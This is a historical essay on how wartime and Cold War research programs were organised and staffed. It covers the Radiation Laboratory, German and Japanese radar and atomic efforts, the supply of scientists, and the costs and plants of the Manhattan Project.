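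The Navy's radar shows how long the work could take without these advantages. In 1930, two engineers at the Naval Research Laboratory asked for money to study radio detection. Their assistant demonstrated a working set in late 1934, and the Navy received its first production set in May 1940. The comparison isn't quite fair to the Navy, because its engineers had to work out much of the basic method that the Rad Lab inherited, in peacetime and with little money. A prototype in an aircraft also needs much more work before an ordinary crew can use it in combat.

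As the Rad Lab grew, some people thought it was becoming too large to be efficient and proposed dividing its work among several universities. NDRC refused. The parts of a radar set have to work together, so a change to the transmitter can force changes to the receiver and the aerial. Having the specialists in one place made these changes easier to coordinate and helped with security. Some work was easier to divide. Research on jamming enemy radar began at the Rad Lab and then moved to Harvard, where a new laboratory grew to about 800 staff. The search for malaria drugs was easier still to divide, because one laboratory could test a compound without knowing another's results. OSRD spread that work across many institutions and tracked the results through a central office.

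### NASA's prime contractors

Twenty years later, NASA also relied on outside organisations, but it paid for hardware that had to fit a larger design, whereas OSRD had usually paid for the study of a problem. NASA gave each major part of the Moon rocket and spacecraft to a prime contractor, which was responsible for delivering that part and for hiring and supervising its own subcontractors. Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V rocket, North American Aviation built the second stage and the command module that carried the crew, Douglas Aircraft built the third stage, and Grumman built the lunar lander.

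The open-ended contracts that suited OSRD would have been dangerous for Apollo. If Boeing had changed the size of its stage without telling North American, the rocket wouldn't have fitted together. NASA therefore needed its own engineers to set requirements, check the contractors' work and control the points where one company's part met another's. This also made choosing a contractor slower. NASA asked companies for proposals for the command module in late July 1961 and selected North American four months later, while OSRD could review a project in a week.

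Contractors let NASA's total workforce grow much faster than its own staff. The agency had fewer than four contractor employees for each of its own in 1960 and about eleven by 1965. Many of them were production workers, but the change shows that a modest government staff could direct a very large outside workforce when the task was as well defined as Apollo's.

### Radar in Germany and Japan

The American record alone can't show how much good organisation mattered, because the United States also had plenty of money, scientists and factories. Germany and Japan make a useful comparison because both, like the United States and Britain, were working on radar by the early 1930s.

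Germany had better radar sets than anyone else when the war began, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015). But its armed services treated each other as competitors. The navy developed an excellent radar for detecting aircraft and didn't tell the air force. Hermann Göring, head of the air force, found out at a demonstration in July 1938. When he got angry, the navy replied that the air force could invent its own. The air force ordered some of the sets anyway, and the navy spent the rest of the war obstructing the air force's dealings with the manufacturer.

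The German government also expected a short war, so it saw little reason to start research that would take years. Baxter (1968), OSRD's official historian, describes the result in *Scientists Against Time* as almost the reverse of the American system. Germany left its academic scientists to their peacetime work or drafted them, and Hitler stopped basic radar research from 1940 to 1942. Industrial researchers received specifications from the military but had little contact with the people who used the equipment. A representative of one large electrical firm complained that only one of its engineers had ever been allowed to watch its best radar in operation.

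Germany's most damaging technical decision came in January 1939, when officials ended work on microwaves to concentrate on longer wavelengths. The decision had less to do with rivalry than with a shortage of technical staff and the lack of a sufficiently powerful microwave source. The Americans didn't have one either until the British gave them the magnetron. The Allies' advantage here was the magnetron and their willingness to share it.

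Germany's later recovery in radar is better evidence for the importance of organisation. The German air force put its radar development under a single authority in May 1942. In February 1943 the Germans recovered a British microwave set from a bomber shot down over Rotterdam. They set up a new research office, put some 3,000 scientific staff to work on captured equipment and had a prototype copy within six months. By late 1944 they had closed most of the technical gap, even though Allied bombing was far heavier than when they fell behind. The captured set was a great help, so better organisation doesn't explain the whole recovery. The recovery also came too late, because by then Germany didn't have enough aircraft to carry the new radars.

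Japan's problems were worse. Its army and navy ran separate radar programs, and Baxter quotes a Japanese scientist's remark that "a general would rather lose the war than shake hands with an admiral." Manufacturers had to keep separate development and production sections for each service. The two services also built incompatible systems for recognising friendly aircraft, so a Japanese army radar operator couldn't tell a Japanese navy plane from an American one.

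Unlike OSRD, which gave contracts to universities, the Japanese services gave small grants to individual scientists, which made it hard to assemble a team around a large problem. They told civilian researchers little about how equipment performed in combat and didn't let them visit radar installations in the field. Early in 1942 Japan created a Board of Technology modelled on OSRD, but it couldn't coordinate military research because the heads of the army and navy answered only to the Emperor. Copying OSRD's structure was of little use without a head in Bush's position, who reported to the President, controlled his own budget and could offer contracts without the services' permission.

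But Japan also had fewer researchers and less industry to organise. By one estimate, it had 5% to 10% as many suitable researchers as the United States needed for a full radar program. Its electronics industry was small and short of good vacuum tubes, and Germany shared little of its technology until late in the war. Better coordination would have helped Japan use its scientists well, but it couldn't have increased their number tenfold.

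Bombing is a weaker explanation for the Japanese delay. By the end of 1944 it had destroyed or forced the relocation of about 80% of Japan's capacity for making microwave equipment. That hurt production, but it can't explain why none of the Japanese ships at the Battle of Midway had radar in June 1942.

### Atomic research in Germany and Japan

German scientists discovered fission, and in 1939 Germany was the only country with an office devoted to its military uses. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the German and American programs still had nearly equal spending and similar results in the winter of 1941–42. They diverged when the next step was to build factories. Roosevelt gave the bomb top priority, while Hitler dismissed the research as "Jewish physics" and the German army kept it at laboratory scale.

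The army had reasonable grounds for its decision. Its scientists were pessimistic, and its officials concluded that nobody could produce a bomb in time to affect the war. Germany was already fighting a long war and needed its scientists and materials for weapons it could use sooner. The Manhattan Project, with far greater resources, exploded its first bomb ten weeks after Germany had surrendered. Germany might well have failed to build one in time even with an organisation as good as America's. Bad luck also contributed, as several methods of separating uranium failed in 1942 and an experimental reactor in Leipzig exploded.

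Japan again divided its effort. The physicist Yoshio Nishina was studying the question for the army when the navy asked him to lead a committee of its own. He proposed combining the two efforts, but the navy refused. Until March 1944 two scientists did most of the work on the army's project, and even in early 1945 it had fewer than 15 full-time staff. The navy later supported a separate group in Kyoto, which tried to design a centrifuge that Japan didn't have the technology to build.

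Merging these groups would have changed very little. In the spring of 1943 Nishina had just over two pounds of uranium oxide for his experiments. Japanese scientists estimated that a serious bomb project would need a tenth of the country's electricity and half of its copper. The army project was already failing when American bombers destroyed its building in April 1945. Its scientists had found two months earlier that their equipment wasn't separating the uranium.

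The American atomic program also had trouble with secrecy. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the uranium committee, received the British MAUD reports in 1941 and locked them in his safe without showing them to his colleagues. The British physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this when he visited in August. He spoke to the committee and then to Bush and other leading scientists, and on 9 October Bush took the case for a bomb to Roosevelt. The mistake resembled the German and Japanese ones, but the Americans recovered within months, partly because scientists could go around an unhelpful official and some could reach the President.

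### How much organisation explains

The argument that organisation made the difference is strongest for radar. The Rad Lab cost about 0.01% of American GDP in an average year, and Germany could have paid for such a laboratory. It also had the engineers, the companies and an early lead in the technology. Resources matter much more in explaining the bomb. In its peak year, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of the output of the world's largest economy, and its sites were beyond the reach of enemy bombers.

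Even for radar, nobody can measure how much of the difference came from organisation. The Office of the Secretary of Defense describes rivalry between the services as the most significant obstacle to Japanese radar, but also reports that American postwar investigators thought the most important cause was the high command's failure to see radar's value. The two are hard to separate, since commanders who valued radar more might have forced the services to cooperate. Strategy may also explain part of the difference, because Germany and Japan planned to win quickly by attacking, and both initially thought of radar as mainly a defensive tool.

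Rivalry can also help. In 1938 the US Navy secretly hired the electronics company RCA to build a radar in competition with its own laboratory's. The two sets went to sea for trials in January 1939. The laboratory's set detected aircraft up to 48 miles away, while RCA's had difficulty beyond five. The Navy then hired RCA to manufacture the laboratory's design. The competition worked because one customer ran the trial and could choose the winner. The German and Japanese services had no such arrangement and kept paying for separate systems even when they clearly needed to work together.

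Gross and Sampat warn that insiders' accounts may flatter OSRD. Baxter wrote the official account, and Bush added a foreword to the 1968 edition in which he credited OSRD's success to its independence from the military and complained that the country had since lost that relationship. Later studies repeat Baxter's explanation of the Rad Lab's success, which begins with its flexible and effective administration, so their agreement with him isn't independent confirmation. Some of the criticism of Germany also comes from an insider with a stake in the question. William Osenberg, who blamed the defeat on Germany's failure to make full use of its scientists, had been in charge of finding military work for them. The contract terms, the payments and the dates of the first tests are more reliable, because OSRD recorded them for its own use during the war.

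## Where the trained people came from, and when they ran out

The wartime programs grew mostly by recruiting scientists from other work, and trained almost no new ones. This is how the Rad Lab could increase its scientific staff 59-fold in under five years, even though turning a high-school graduate into a researcher took at least six. But the programs couldn't all keep growing this way, because a scientist who joined one of them was no longer available to the others.

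### The national stock in 1940

Research spending gives a rough idea of how many researchers the United States had before the war. In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his 1945 report to the President (republished by the National Science Foundation, NSF 2023), Vannevar Bush estimated that in 1940 industry spent $240 million on research, the government's own scientific agencies $69 million, colleges and universities $31 million, and endowed research institutes $4.5 million. The total was about $345 million. If a researcher cost between $5,000 and $10,000 a year, including assistants and equipment, the country had roughly 35,000 to 70,000 researchers.

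The result is accurate only to an order of magnitude, because that cost per researcher is an assumption and Bush warned that his spending figures involved arbitrary definitions. It also leaves out engineers who worked in design and production rather than research.

OSRD alone took a large share of these people. Gross and Sampat say it engaged tens of thousands of scientists, and its spending in 1945 equaled 48% of the country's research spending in 1940. Its share of researchers was probably lower than 48%, since prices had risen and military projects needed a lot of equipment. But that figure excludes the Manhattan Project and the armed forces' own laboratories. The war programs together may well have absorbed around half of the country's researchers, though spending figures can't confirm this.

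Universities came under the most pressure. OSRD's ten largest university contractors received $284 million over five years, or about $57 million a year, nearly twice what all American colleges and universities had spent on research in 1940. Some of the money paid for hardware and overhead, so the number of university researchers didn't double. But a sector that small could not staff large laboratories for long without emptying its own departments.

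The government tried to count the trained people available. Science News' *Great Roster of Scientists and Experts Now in Making* (1940) announced the effort that August, two months after Bush's meeting with Roosevelt. The resulting National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel later became part of the War Manpower Commission, which managed the civilian labour supply. The Roster's second bulletin, the War Manpower Commission's *Personnel situation in physics* (1942), covered only physics.

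### University scientists

Most senior scientists joined a war laboratory because somebody they knew asked them to. The physicist Henry Smyth compared wartime recruitment to a chain letter in *Scientific Manpower*, a December 1950 address. The first members of a project brought in people they knew, who then brought in their own friends and former students. Smyth had chaired Princeton's physics department throughout the war, so he had seen this from a university that was losing its staff.

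The Rad Lab quickly found its first recruits by this method. In late October 1940 about 600 scientists came to Boston for a conference on applied nuclear physics. NDRC's microwave committee arranged laboratory visits and seminars on microwave techniques for them. On 30 October about two dozen recruits attended a lunch, signed secrecy agreements and learned what the new laboratory was for. Isidor Rabi soon arrived from Columbia with two of his students, and Luis Alvarez and Edwin McMillan came from Berkeley.

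Recruiters looked for radar engineers at a nuclear physics conference because many nuclear physicists had relevant experience from building particle accelerators, which use high-frequency radio waves to speed up particles. Ernest Lawrence, who had built the leading accelerator laboratory at Berkeley, turned down the job of directing the Rad Lab but did much of its recruiting. By 1945 the Rad Lab's staff came from 69 academic institutions.

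The Manhattan Project drew on the same departments. The Nuclear Museum describes laboratories at Berkeley, Columbia and Chicago as the core of early uranium research and says that universities later supplied much of the manpower at Los Alamos. The museum's claim that the vast majority of American research before the war took place in universities may be true of basic research, but Bush's figures for 1940 show industry and government spending nearly nine times as much on research as universities and research institutes did.

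The field was small at first. The National Academies' *The Academy in World War II* names ten scientists at six institutions whose work by March 1940 had shown that concentrated uranium-235 could produce a huge explosion. Five of the ten were at Columbia.

The Rad Lab also hired astronomers, mathematicians, physiologists and anthropologists, and even people from architecture, music and political science. They enlarged the pool of recruits somewhat, but physicists still ran the laboratory and made up most of its research staff.

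### Industry and scientists from abroad

Companies had more researchers than universities did, and OSRD usually left them where they were, contracting with employers such as General Electric and Bell Telephone Laboratories to have them work on military problems. The Rad Lab also exchanged technical staff with its industrial partners and hired some people directly from companies. Academics on leave received salaries tied to their university pay, while recruits from industry earned more. By 1942 the gap was wide enough that administrators worried about morale and allowed selective merit raises.

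Moving more people out of industry would have helped less than you would expect from their numbers. In 1950 Smyth proposed taking most of the chemists from cosmetics companies and most of the physicists from television companies for defence work. He expected this to provide a fair number of qualified senior scientists and many more who could work under direction, but very few people able to lead original weapons research and almost nobody for basic research.

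Refugees from Europe added to the supply of trained researchers in the United States, although European universities had trained them. Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller had all left Hungary. When Roosevelt set up the uranium committee in October 1939, its members were government scientists and military officers, and the three served as consultants. The National Academies' history describes them as among the most knowledgeable nuclear physicists in the country. They mattered for what they knew, since there were far too few of them to change the national total much.

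The same was true of the British mission. Edward Bowen, the radar scientist who demonstrated the magnetron to the microwave committee, stayed on as British liaison at the Rad Lab and flew on one of its early test flights. Denis Robinson later replaced him. Britain gained more staff from the arrangement than the United States did. The Rad Lab opened a British branch in September 1943, which grew to about 100 staff, mostly working at air bases in Britain and on the continent.

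### Technicians, soldiers and women

A laboratory can hire technicians from a much larger pool than it can hire physicists. As the draft took its male technicians, draftsmen and mechanics, the Rad Lab recruited and trained women to replace them. Women made up 36% of its workforce by 1945. The number doing technical jobs usually held by men was about the same as the number doing secretarial and clerical work, which suggests roughly 700 women in technical posts. A few were on the research staff.

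Hiring women was one of the few ways the laboratory added to the supply of technical labour instead of taking it from another research group. It also let physicists spend less time on drafting and machine work. But experienced researchers remained scarce, because women without scientific training needed as many years to become physicists as untrained men did.

The Army also supplied technical staff. Smyth describes a large detachment of soldiers at Los Alamos "more familiar with slide rules than guns." The laboratory gave them work that matched their scientific qualifications and largely ignored their rank and pay. He credits this informality with some of the war laboratories' success. He also says the services entirely wasted the training of many other young scientists in uniform.

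A postwar survey covered 15,000 scientists who had served in the armed forces, more than twelve times the Rad Lab's peak scientific staff. Many did technical work in uniform, so not all of them were lost to research. Even so, placing trained people better could have helped as much as opening a new laboratory.

The American Association of Physics Teachers prepared a report for the US Office of Education on changing physics teaching to meet wartime needs. Meanwhile, many of its members, including several officers, had left teaching to work for the government or in war laboratories. These departures removed people who could teach short technical courses while demand for those courses was growing.

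### Competition for the same people

The shortage of physicists began before the United States entered the war. Science News published *U. S. Calls for Physicists Needed in Defense Program* (1940) in the month the Rad Lab opened. It followed with *Officials Foresee Serious Shortage of Physicists* (1941) in May, more than six months before Pearl Harbor, and *Shortage of Physicists a National Emergency* (1942) the next August. Headlines tend to exaggerate, but these match Smyth's account, which dates the start of the scientists' war to the summer or fall of 1940 and full mobilisation to some time in 1942. After that, a new project could get experienced physicists only by taking them from an existing one.

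Los Alamos was the most important new project to do so. According to Gosling, its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, spent the first three months of 1943 travelling the country to recruit scientists. They came from universities including Princeton, Chicago and MIT, and from the Manhattan Project's own laboratory in Chicago. He also recruited Robert Bacher, a leading physicist at the Rad Lab. Rabi stayed with radar but became a consultant to Los Alamos.

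Bacher joined on condition that he would resign the moment the laboratory came under military control. This shows how much bargaining power the best physicists had, since few people could have set such a condition for the Army's top-priority project in wartime.

Nobody had a good way to decide which scientists should go to which project. Smyth says that scientists had to choose between rival offers without enough information, and often had to ask OSRD's leaders for advice. Except where OSRD intervened, recruitment through friends favoured projects that had started early and were already strong. New projects had trouble finding staff, and projects that were nearly finished were reluctant to let people go. A government trying to expand research quickly therefore faces a tradeoff, because the quickest way to staff the first laboratories makes it harder to staff later ones.

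Basic research also suffered. Smyth says it stopped almost completely, partly because recruiters kept telling scientists it didn't matter and nobody argued otherwise. Some of the wartime growth therefore came from taking people away from other work, a loss that the programs' own staff figures don't show.

The same thing can happen when governments compete for research in peacetime. Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* studied tax credits that American states offered for research and development (R&D) between 1981 and 2004. The credits increased R&D in the states that offered them, but nearly all of the increase came from other states, so the country as a whole gained very little.

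### The draft and the lost graduates

OSRD also had to compete with the Army for young men. One job of its Scientific Personnel office was to get draft deferments for OSRD employees and contractors' staff. Young scientists were especially valuable in radar because they often had training in microwave techniques that older scientists lacked.

In spring 1944 the head of Selective Service in Massachusetts demanded fifty men from the Rad Lab. Karl Compton, MIT's president, protested to the Under Secretary of War that morale had reached "an all-time low" and that his best colleagues could think of little else. Bush and OSRD intervened, and the laboratory kept the men. Fifty people would have been about 4% of the scientists and engineers it had at its peak, but the dispute still reached the Under Secretary of War, which suggests they would have been hard to replace.

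Students had less protection. Hector Hetherington of the University of Glasgow, quoted in Time during the war, had warned the Americans that they could turn a chemist into a soldier, but "you cannot turn a fighting man into a chemist." An official engineering committee later asked for temporary deferments for students at recognised engineering schools. But according to Bush, the armed forces took every physically fit graduate student who wasn't doing war research. Hardly any students over 18 completed a normal scientific education after 1940, apart from some in military medical and engineering programs and a few men unfit for service.

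Bush estimated that the war had reduced the number of bachelor's degrees in science and technology by about 150,000, and he expected a shortfall of about 17,000 advanced degrees by 1955. The second figure is more relevant to research capacity because it covers people trained to do original work. It is also a forecast, and Bush had a reason to stress the damage because he was using the figure to argue for federal scholarships. But Smyth, who wanted a different policy, agreed that the country had trained almost no new scientists between 1940 and 1945.

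Government scholarships would have made up such a loss only slowly. The plan Bush put forward would have supported 6,000 new undergraduates and 300 new graduate students each year. Even if none of them would otherwise have studied science, replacing the missing bachelor's degrees would have taken 25 years, and replacing the advanced degrees 57. As a quicker remedy, Bush urged the services to search their records for men with scientific talent and send them back to their studies as soon as possible.

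### Weeks or years

People who already had a scientific education could learn a new field in weeks. Neither the Rad Lab's first physicists nor any other American had built a microwave radar, but they had a set working on the roof eight weeks after the laboratory opened. It used separate aerials for sending and receiving, and the two wouldn't fit in an aircraft. Using a single aerial required a switch that could protect the receiver from the outgoing pulse and then let in the faint echo within microseconds. Jim Lawson, one of the few staff members with a strong background in amateur radio, led the team that built one by 10 January 1941.

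Technicians also learned much of their work on the job, and the Rad Lab could replace drafted men while its projects continued. Training a new researcher took much longer. Bush calculated that students leaving high school in 1945 wouldn't be ready for effective research until 1951. Smyth put the minimum at four years of specialised training, and said many scientists needed ten to fifteen years of training and experience.

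None of the wartime programs lasted long enough to train a researcher from high school onward. A student who left high school when the Army's bomb project began would still have been an undergraduate when the bomb was tested. The programs could at most help people who were already near the end of their training.

Starting even earlier wouldn't have helped much without changes to schools. According to the NSF edition of Bush's report, of every 1,000 American children in fifth grade, 600 left education before the end of high school and only 72 finished college. Many left because they couldn't afford to continue. The country probably had many more potential scientists than it trained, but educating them would have taken a decade or more.

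### Apollo and the aerospace industry

Apollo lasted longer than the wartime programs, but most of the engineers who designed its rockets and spacecraft must also have been working or studying before it began. Someone who left high school when Kennedy proposed the Moon landing in May 1961 could have finished graduate study in about 1967, when NASA's budget and workforce were already shrinking.

Many of Apollo's trained people came from the aircraft and missile industry. Boeing, North American, Douglas and Grumman already had design offices, test engineers and experienced managers. When NASA gave them contracts, they could move their own staff from military projects to Apollo. The contractors' headcounts don't show how many of their new employees came from military work and how many were new graduates.

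Apollo also had more trained people to draw on than the wartime programs did. The historian David Kaiser says in *American Physics in the Cold War* that physics grew twice as fast as any other university field after the war. The government also decided after the war to defer college students from the draft, at a time of acute need for scientists (Stone 2026, *‘The Danger Lies in the Future’*). These changes took years to have much effect. At the end of 1950, Smyth still thought the shortage was obvious to anyone trying to hire a senior scientist. In 1951, the American Institute of Physics listed more than five times as many jobs as in 1950, while the number of physicists looking for work through it fell by 16%.

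### What extra money buys

When trained people are scarce, a larger research budget may mostly raise their pay. Most R&D spending goes to salaries, and higher pay attracts relatively few additional researchers. Using American survey data on wages, Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that government R&D spending significantly raised scientists' wages, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, didn't get similar raises.

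Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how well R&D policy works may be 30% to 50% too high. Government funding raises researchers' wages even at private companies that receive none of it, so some of these companies do less research.

The *supply elasticity* measures how strongly the number of researchers responds to pay. If it is ε, a 1% rise in pay increases the number of researchers by about ε%. With a constant elasticity, the number of researchers L depends on the wage w as follows, where A is a constant:

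L = A × w^ε

The wage bill is the wage times the number of researchers, or A × w^(1+ε). If the government doubles the wage bill, the number of researchers therefore grows by a factor of

2^(ε / (1+ε))

For an elasticity of 0.5, this is 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Doubling the wage bill buys only 26% more researchers, and everyone's pay rises by 59%. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

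| Supply elasticity | More researchers when the wage bill doubles | Rise in pay | Growth in wage bill needed to double researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 100% | impossible |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% | 8-fold |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 4-fold |
| 2 | 59% | 26% | 2.8-fold |
| No limit on supply | 100% | none | 2-fold |

The calculation applies to a country or a whole field. A single laboratory can hire from everyone else, so it faces a much higher elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, the Rad Lab would have had to raise pay about 3,500-fold to get 59 times as many scientists. It based its academics' salaries on their previous ones. They came because colleagues asked them to, because the war made the work seem urgent, and in some cases perhaps because a research post protected them from the draft.

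Wages are therefore a poor guide to how scarce scientists were during the war. The scarcity appeared in other ways, such as rival offers and arguments with draft boards. In peacetime, scientists can more easily refuse to move, so a government that wants them has to pay more.

The elasticity also depends on how long the government is willing to wait. Higher pay can persuade a physicist to change jobs within weeks, but this doesn't increase the number of physicists in the country. Higher pay can increase that number by persuading students to choose physics, but this takes at least six years.

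## Materials, factories and electric power in the Manhattan Project

Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, more than two years before its physicists had enough material to test a bomb. A bomb needed kilograms of either uranium-235 or plutonium, but at the start of 1943 the United States had only tiny samples, so the Army had to build an industry to make enough. The date of the first bomb therefore depended on factories, scarce metals and electric power as well as on research.

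### Where the money went

The fullest breakdown of costs comes from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which takes its figures from Hewlett and Anderson's history. They run to the end of 1945:

| Site or purpose | Cost | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K-25, gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee | $512 million | 27% |
| Y-12, electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge | $478 million | 25% |
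| Hanford, plutonium works in Washington State | $390 million | 21% |
| Oak Ridge headquarters and utilities | $156 million | 8% |
| Uranium, graphite and other special materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Clinton Laboratories, with the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge | $27 million | 1% |
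| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |
| S-50, thermal diffusion plant at Oak Ridge | $16 million | 1% |
| Total | $1,890 million | |

The total is lower than the $2.2 billion in *Manhattan Project* (2010), Gosling's official history for the Department of Energy. The higher figure probably includes the Army's spending in 1946.

Los Alamos, other research and Clinton Laboratories together cost $171 million, or 9% of the project's total cost. Overhead was another 2%, and the remaining 89% went to making fissile material, the uranium-235 or plutonium that explodes in a bomb. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the plants alone at about 80%. It also quotes Oppenheimer, who told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

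The research was still a large effort by the standards of the time. Gross and Sampat report that OSRD had placed roughly 100 contracts for fission research before the Army took over. The $171 million was slightly more than OSRD spent on all its work in 1945, though Los Alamos cost less than MIT's radar contracts. The 9% figure is probably too low, because DuPont and other companies did much of their development work while building the plants, and the accounts don't list it separately.

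The split between "plant" and "operations" that Wellerstein takes from Hewlett and Anderson has a similar problem. It puts 73% of all spending under plant, which he interprets as construction and other one-off costs. But plant includes 91% of the research and development line, so it must cover more than buildings and machinery.

Research's share of the money is also a poor measure of how much it affected the schedule. In the autumn of 1942, Oppenheimer's group of theorists concluded that a bomb would need about twice as much fissile material as they had thought six months earlier. In July 1943, Los Alamos warned that a bomb would need three times as much as earlier estimated. Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12, which was already under construction.

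### From ore to fissile material

Both routes to a bomb started with uranium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of the natural metal, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions and weighs only about 1% more. Enrichment, or raising the share of uranium-235, has to use that small difference in weight.

The project considered four ways to separate uranium isotopes. The electromagnetic method sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones followed a tighter curve. Gaseous diffusion pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules crossed slightly more often. The centrifuge method spun the gas, and thermal diffusion separated the isotopes in a liquid uranium compound, using tall columns hot on one side and cold on the other.

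Plutonium doesn't exist in nature in significant quantities, but uranium-238 turns into it after absorbing a neutron, according to the Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations*. The neutrons came from a chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, then called a pile. Chemists could separate the plutonium from the uranium because they are different elements, but the used uranium was so radioactive that the work had to be done by remote control behind thick concrete.

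The reactors also needed graphite to slow neutrons, and it had to be very pure because impurities would absorb neutrons. Shortages of graphite and uranium delayed Fermi's first pile in Chicago, which contained 400 tons of graphite, 6 tons of uranium metal and 50 tons of uranium oxide. Each of Hanford's three production reactors was designed to use 1,200 tons of graphite and 200 tons of uranium. The project spent more on raw materials than on Los Alamos.

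### Paying for several routes at once

By the spring of 1942, OSRD's uranium committee had four candidates: the centrifuge, gaseous diffusion, the electromagnetic method and the plutonium reactor. The committee couldn't tell which was most promising, so it recommended moving all four into pilot plants and production planning. This was a policy of *parallel approaches*, which means paying for several methods of reaching the same goal at once because nobody knows which will work.

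Groves wanted to narrow the choice by the end of the year. In November the Military Policy Committee, which oversaw the project, cancelled the centrifuge because parts of the test model kept failing from vibration. It moved the other three methods to full scale without pilot plants. The uranium committee ranked gaseous diffusion below both the electromagnetic plant and the first reactor.

Within a month, a review committee under Warren Lewis, an MIT professor, had ranked gaseous diffusion first. It thought the electromagnetic method could never produce enough uranium-235 to matter and wanted only a small plant. Conant disagreed, arguing that a gaseous diffusion plant would produce no enriched uranium until all of it was running, while the electromagnetic method might yield a bomb in 1944. They compromised on the size of the electromagnetic plant, and Roosevelt approved the full set of plants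 on 28 December, along with others to make heavy water.

These reversals are the best argument for the policy. Experts who had visited every laboratory still couldn't rank the methods reliably, and they passed over thermal diffusion, which later proved useful. Bush and Conant received reports on it in the summer of 1942 but decided it would take too long to make a major contribution. Two years later Groves rushed to build a plant for it.

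Pursuing several approaches in parallel was expensive. The enrichment plants, Hanford and the heavy water plants together cost $1.42 billion, while the most expensive single plant, K-25, cost $512 million. Parallel approaches therefore added as much as $900 million, nearly half the cost of the project. The waste was probably smaller than this, since none of the uranium plants was likely to produce enough bomb material alone by 1945. Some of the spending was insurance, such as the heavy water plants, which were built in case graphite worked badly in the reactors. The project never used much of the heavy water.

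Plutonium turned out to yield far more bombs per dollar than enriched uranium. The three enrichment plants cost $1.0 billion and by August 1945 had supplied uranium for one bomb, which was dropped on Hiroshima. Hanford cost $390 million, and by then it had made enough plutonium for the test device and two more bombs, according to the Department of Energy's *Hanford Reactors*. But a plutonium bomb needed a harder design, which Los Alamos adopted only in 1944 and had to test. If that design had failed, only uranium could have produced a bomb in 1945.

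Pursuing several approaches at once costs far less in a laboratory than in full-scale plants. Seaborg's chemists and DuPont pursued four methods of extracting plutonium and developed two of them seriously. In May 1943 DuPont chose the one based on bismuth phosphate, although even Seaborg saw little difference between the two. The pilot plant later showed that bismuth phosphate didn't suit one stage of the process and that the rejected method, based on lanthanum fluoride, worked well there, so Hanford used both. Continuing to work on the second method had taken a few chemists' time, whereas doing the same with enrichment plants cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

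### The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford

Every full-scale plant met trouble that small experiments hadn't revealed:

| Plant | Decision | Construction began | First output | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Y-12, electromagnetic | Late 1942 | February 1943 | About 200 grams of 12% uranium-235 by end of February 1944 | Magnet and electrical failures |
| K-25, gaseous diffusion | Late 1942 | June 1943 (power station), September 1943 (main building) | Early 1945 | No adequate barrier |
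| S-50, thermal diffusion | Mid-1944 | 1944 | By early 1945 | Late start |
| X-10, pilot reactor | Late 1942 | February 1943 | Plutonium by end of November 1943 | Faulty seals on uranium slugs |
| Hanford, B Reactor | Late 1942 | June 1943 | Irradiated uranium on 25 December 1944 | Labour shortages, then loss of reactivity |

Y-12 consisted of "racetracks", rings of vacuum tanks between large magnets. In January 1943 Groves told the contractors to have the first racetrack of 96 tanks running by 1 July, although Berkeley hadn't finished designing the tanks. Draftsmen soon couldn't produce blueprints fast enough for the builders. When operators tried the first racetrack that autumn, tanks leaked and moved out of line, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut it down on 15 December. The second racetrack started in January and also broke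 down repeatedly. The first four didn't run together until April, four months late.

The Department of Energy attributes these breakdowns to the decision to skip a pilot plant for Y-12. That is probably right, but the decision may still have saved time. DuPont needed about nine months to build X-10, the pilot reactor, and get it working. The breakdowns delayed Y-12 by four months, so a pilot plant would have saved time only if it had taken less than that.

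K-25's problem, the barrier, was harder to solve with money. The plant's U-shaped building, half a mile long with two million square feet of floor, went up before anyone could make a satisfactory barrier. Nickel was the leading material, but only a small share of what manufacturers made met specifications. In late summer 1943 Groves cut the most troublesome part of the planned plant, so K-25 would enrich uranium only to about 50% and Y-12 would finish the enrichment. In early 1944 he ordered a crash program to develop the barrier. By that summer even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, had given up on it.

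Help came from the Navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the project. Philip Abelson was building a small thermal diffusion plant at the Philadelphia Naval Yard to help develop reactors for submarines. In April 1944 Oppenheimer told Groves that slightly enriched uranium from Abelson's plant could feed Y-12. Abelson's plant had 100 columns, and Groves gave a contractor ninety days to bring a plant with 2,142, called S-50, into operation. S-50 needed a great deal of steam, which K-25's nearly complete power station could supply. It cost only $16 million, partly because it could use equipment the Army had already bought for K-25, which was running late.

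By the spring of 1945 Oak Ridge was running its plants in series. S-50 enriched uranium slightly, K-25 enriched it further, and Y-12 brought it to the level a bomb needed. Each plant had disappointed as a separate route, but the combination worked because one plant could further enrich another's output. Partial solutions to many other research problems can't be combined this way, so Oak Ridge is a favorable example of what parallel approaches can achieve.

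### Silver, copper and priority ratings

Money also couldn't guarantee supplies during the war. The War Production Board, which controlled American industry, gave orders priority ratings, and factories had to fill the higher-rated ones first. The bomb project's record of this system is an internal history by the Manhattan District (1947).

From July 1942 the project had a priority rating of AA-3, the same as other war construction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserved higher ratings for programs such as landing craft, aircraft, rubber and high-octane gasoline. An ordinary rating also helped to hide the project's importance. On 26 September, nine days after Groves took command, he received authority to give AAA, the highest rating, to any item he couldn't otherwise get in time. The project's officers in Washington could issue AAA ratings without explaining what the goods were for, and no other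 program had such an arrangement.

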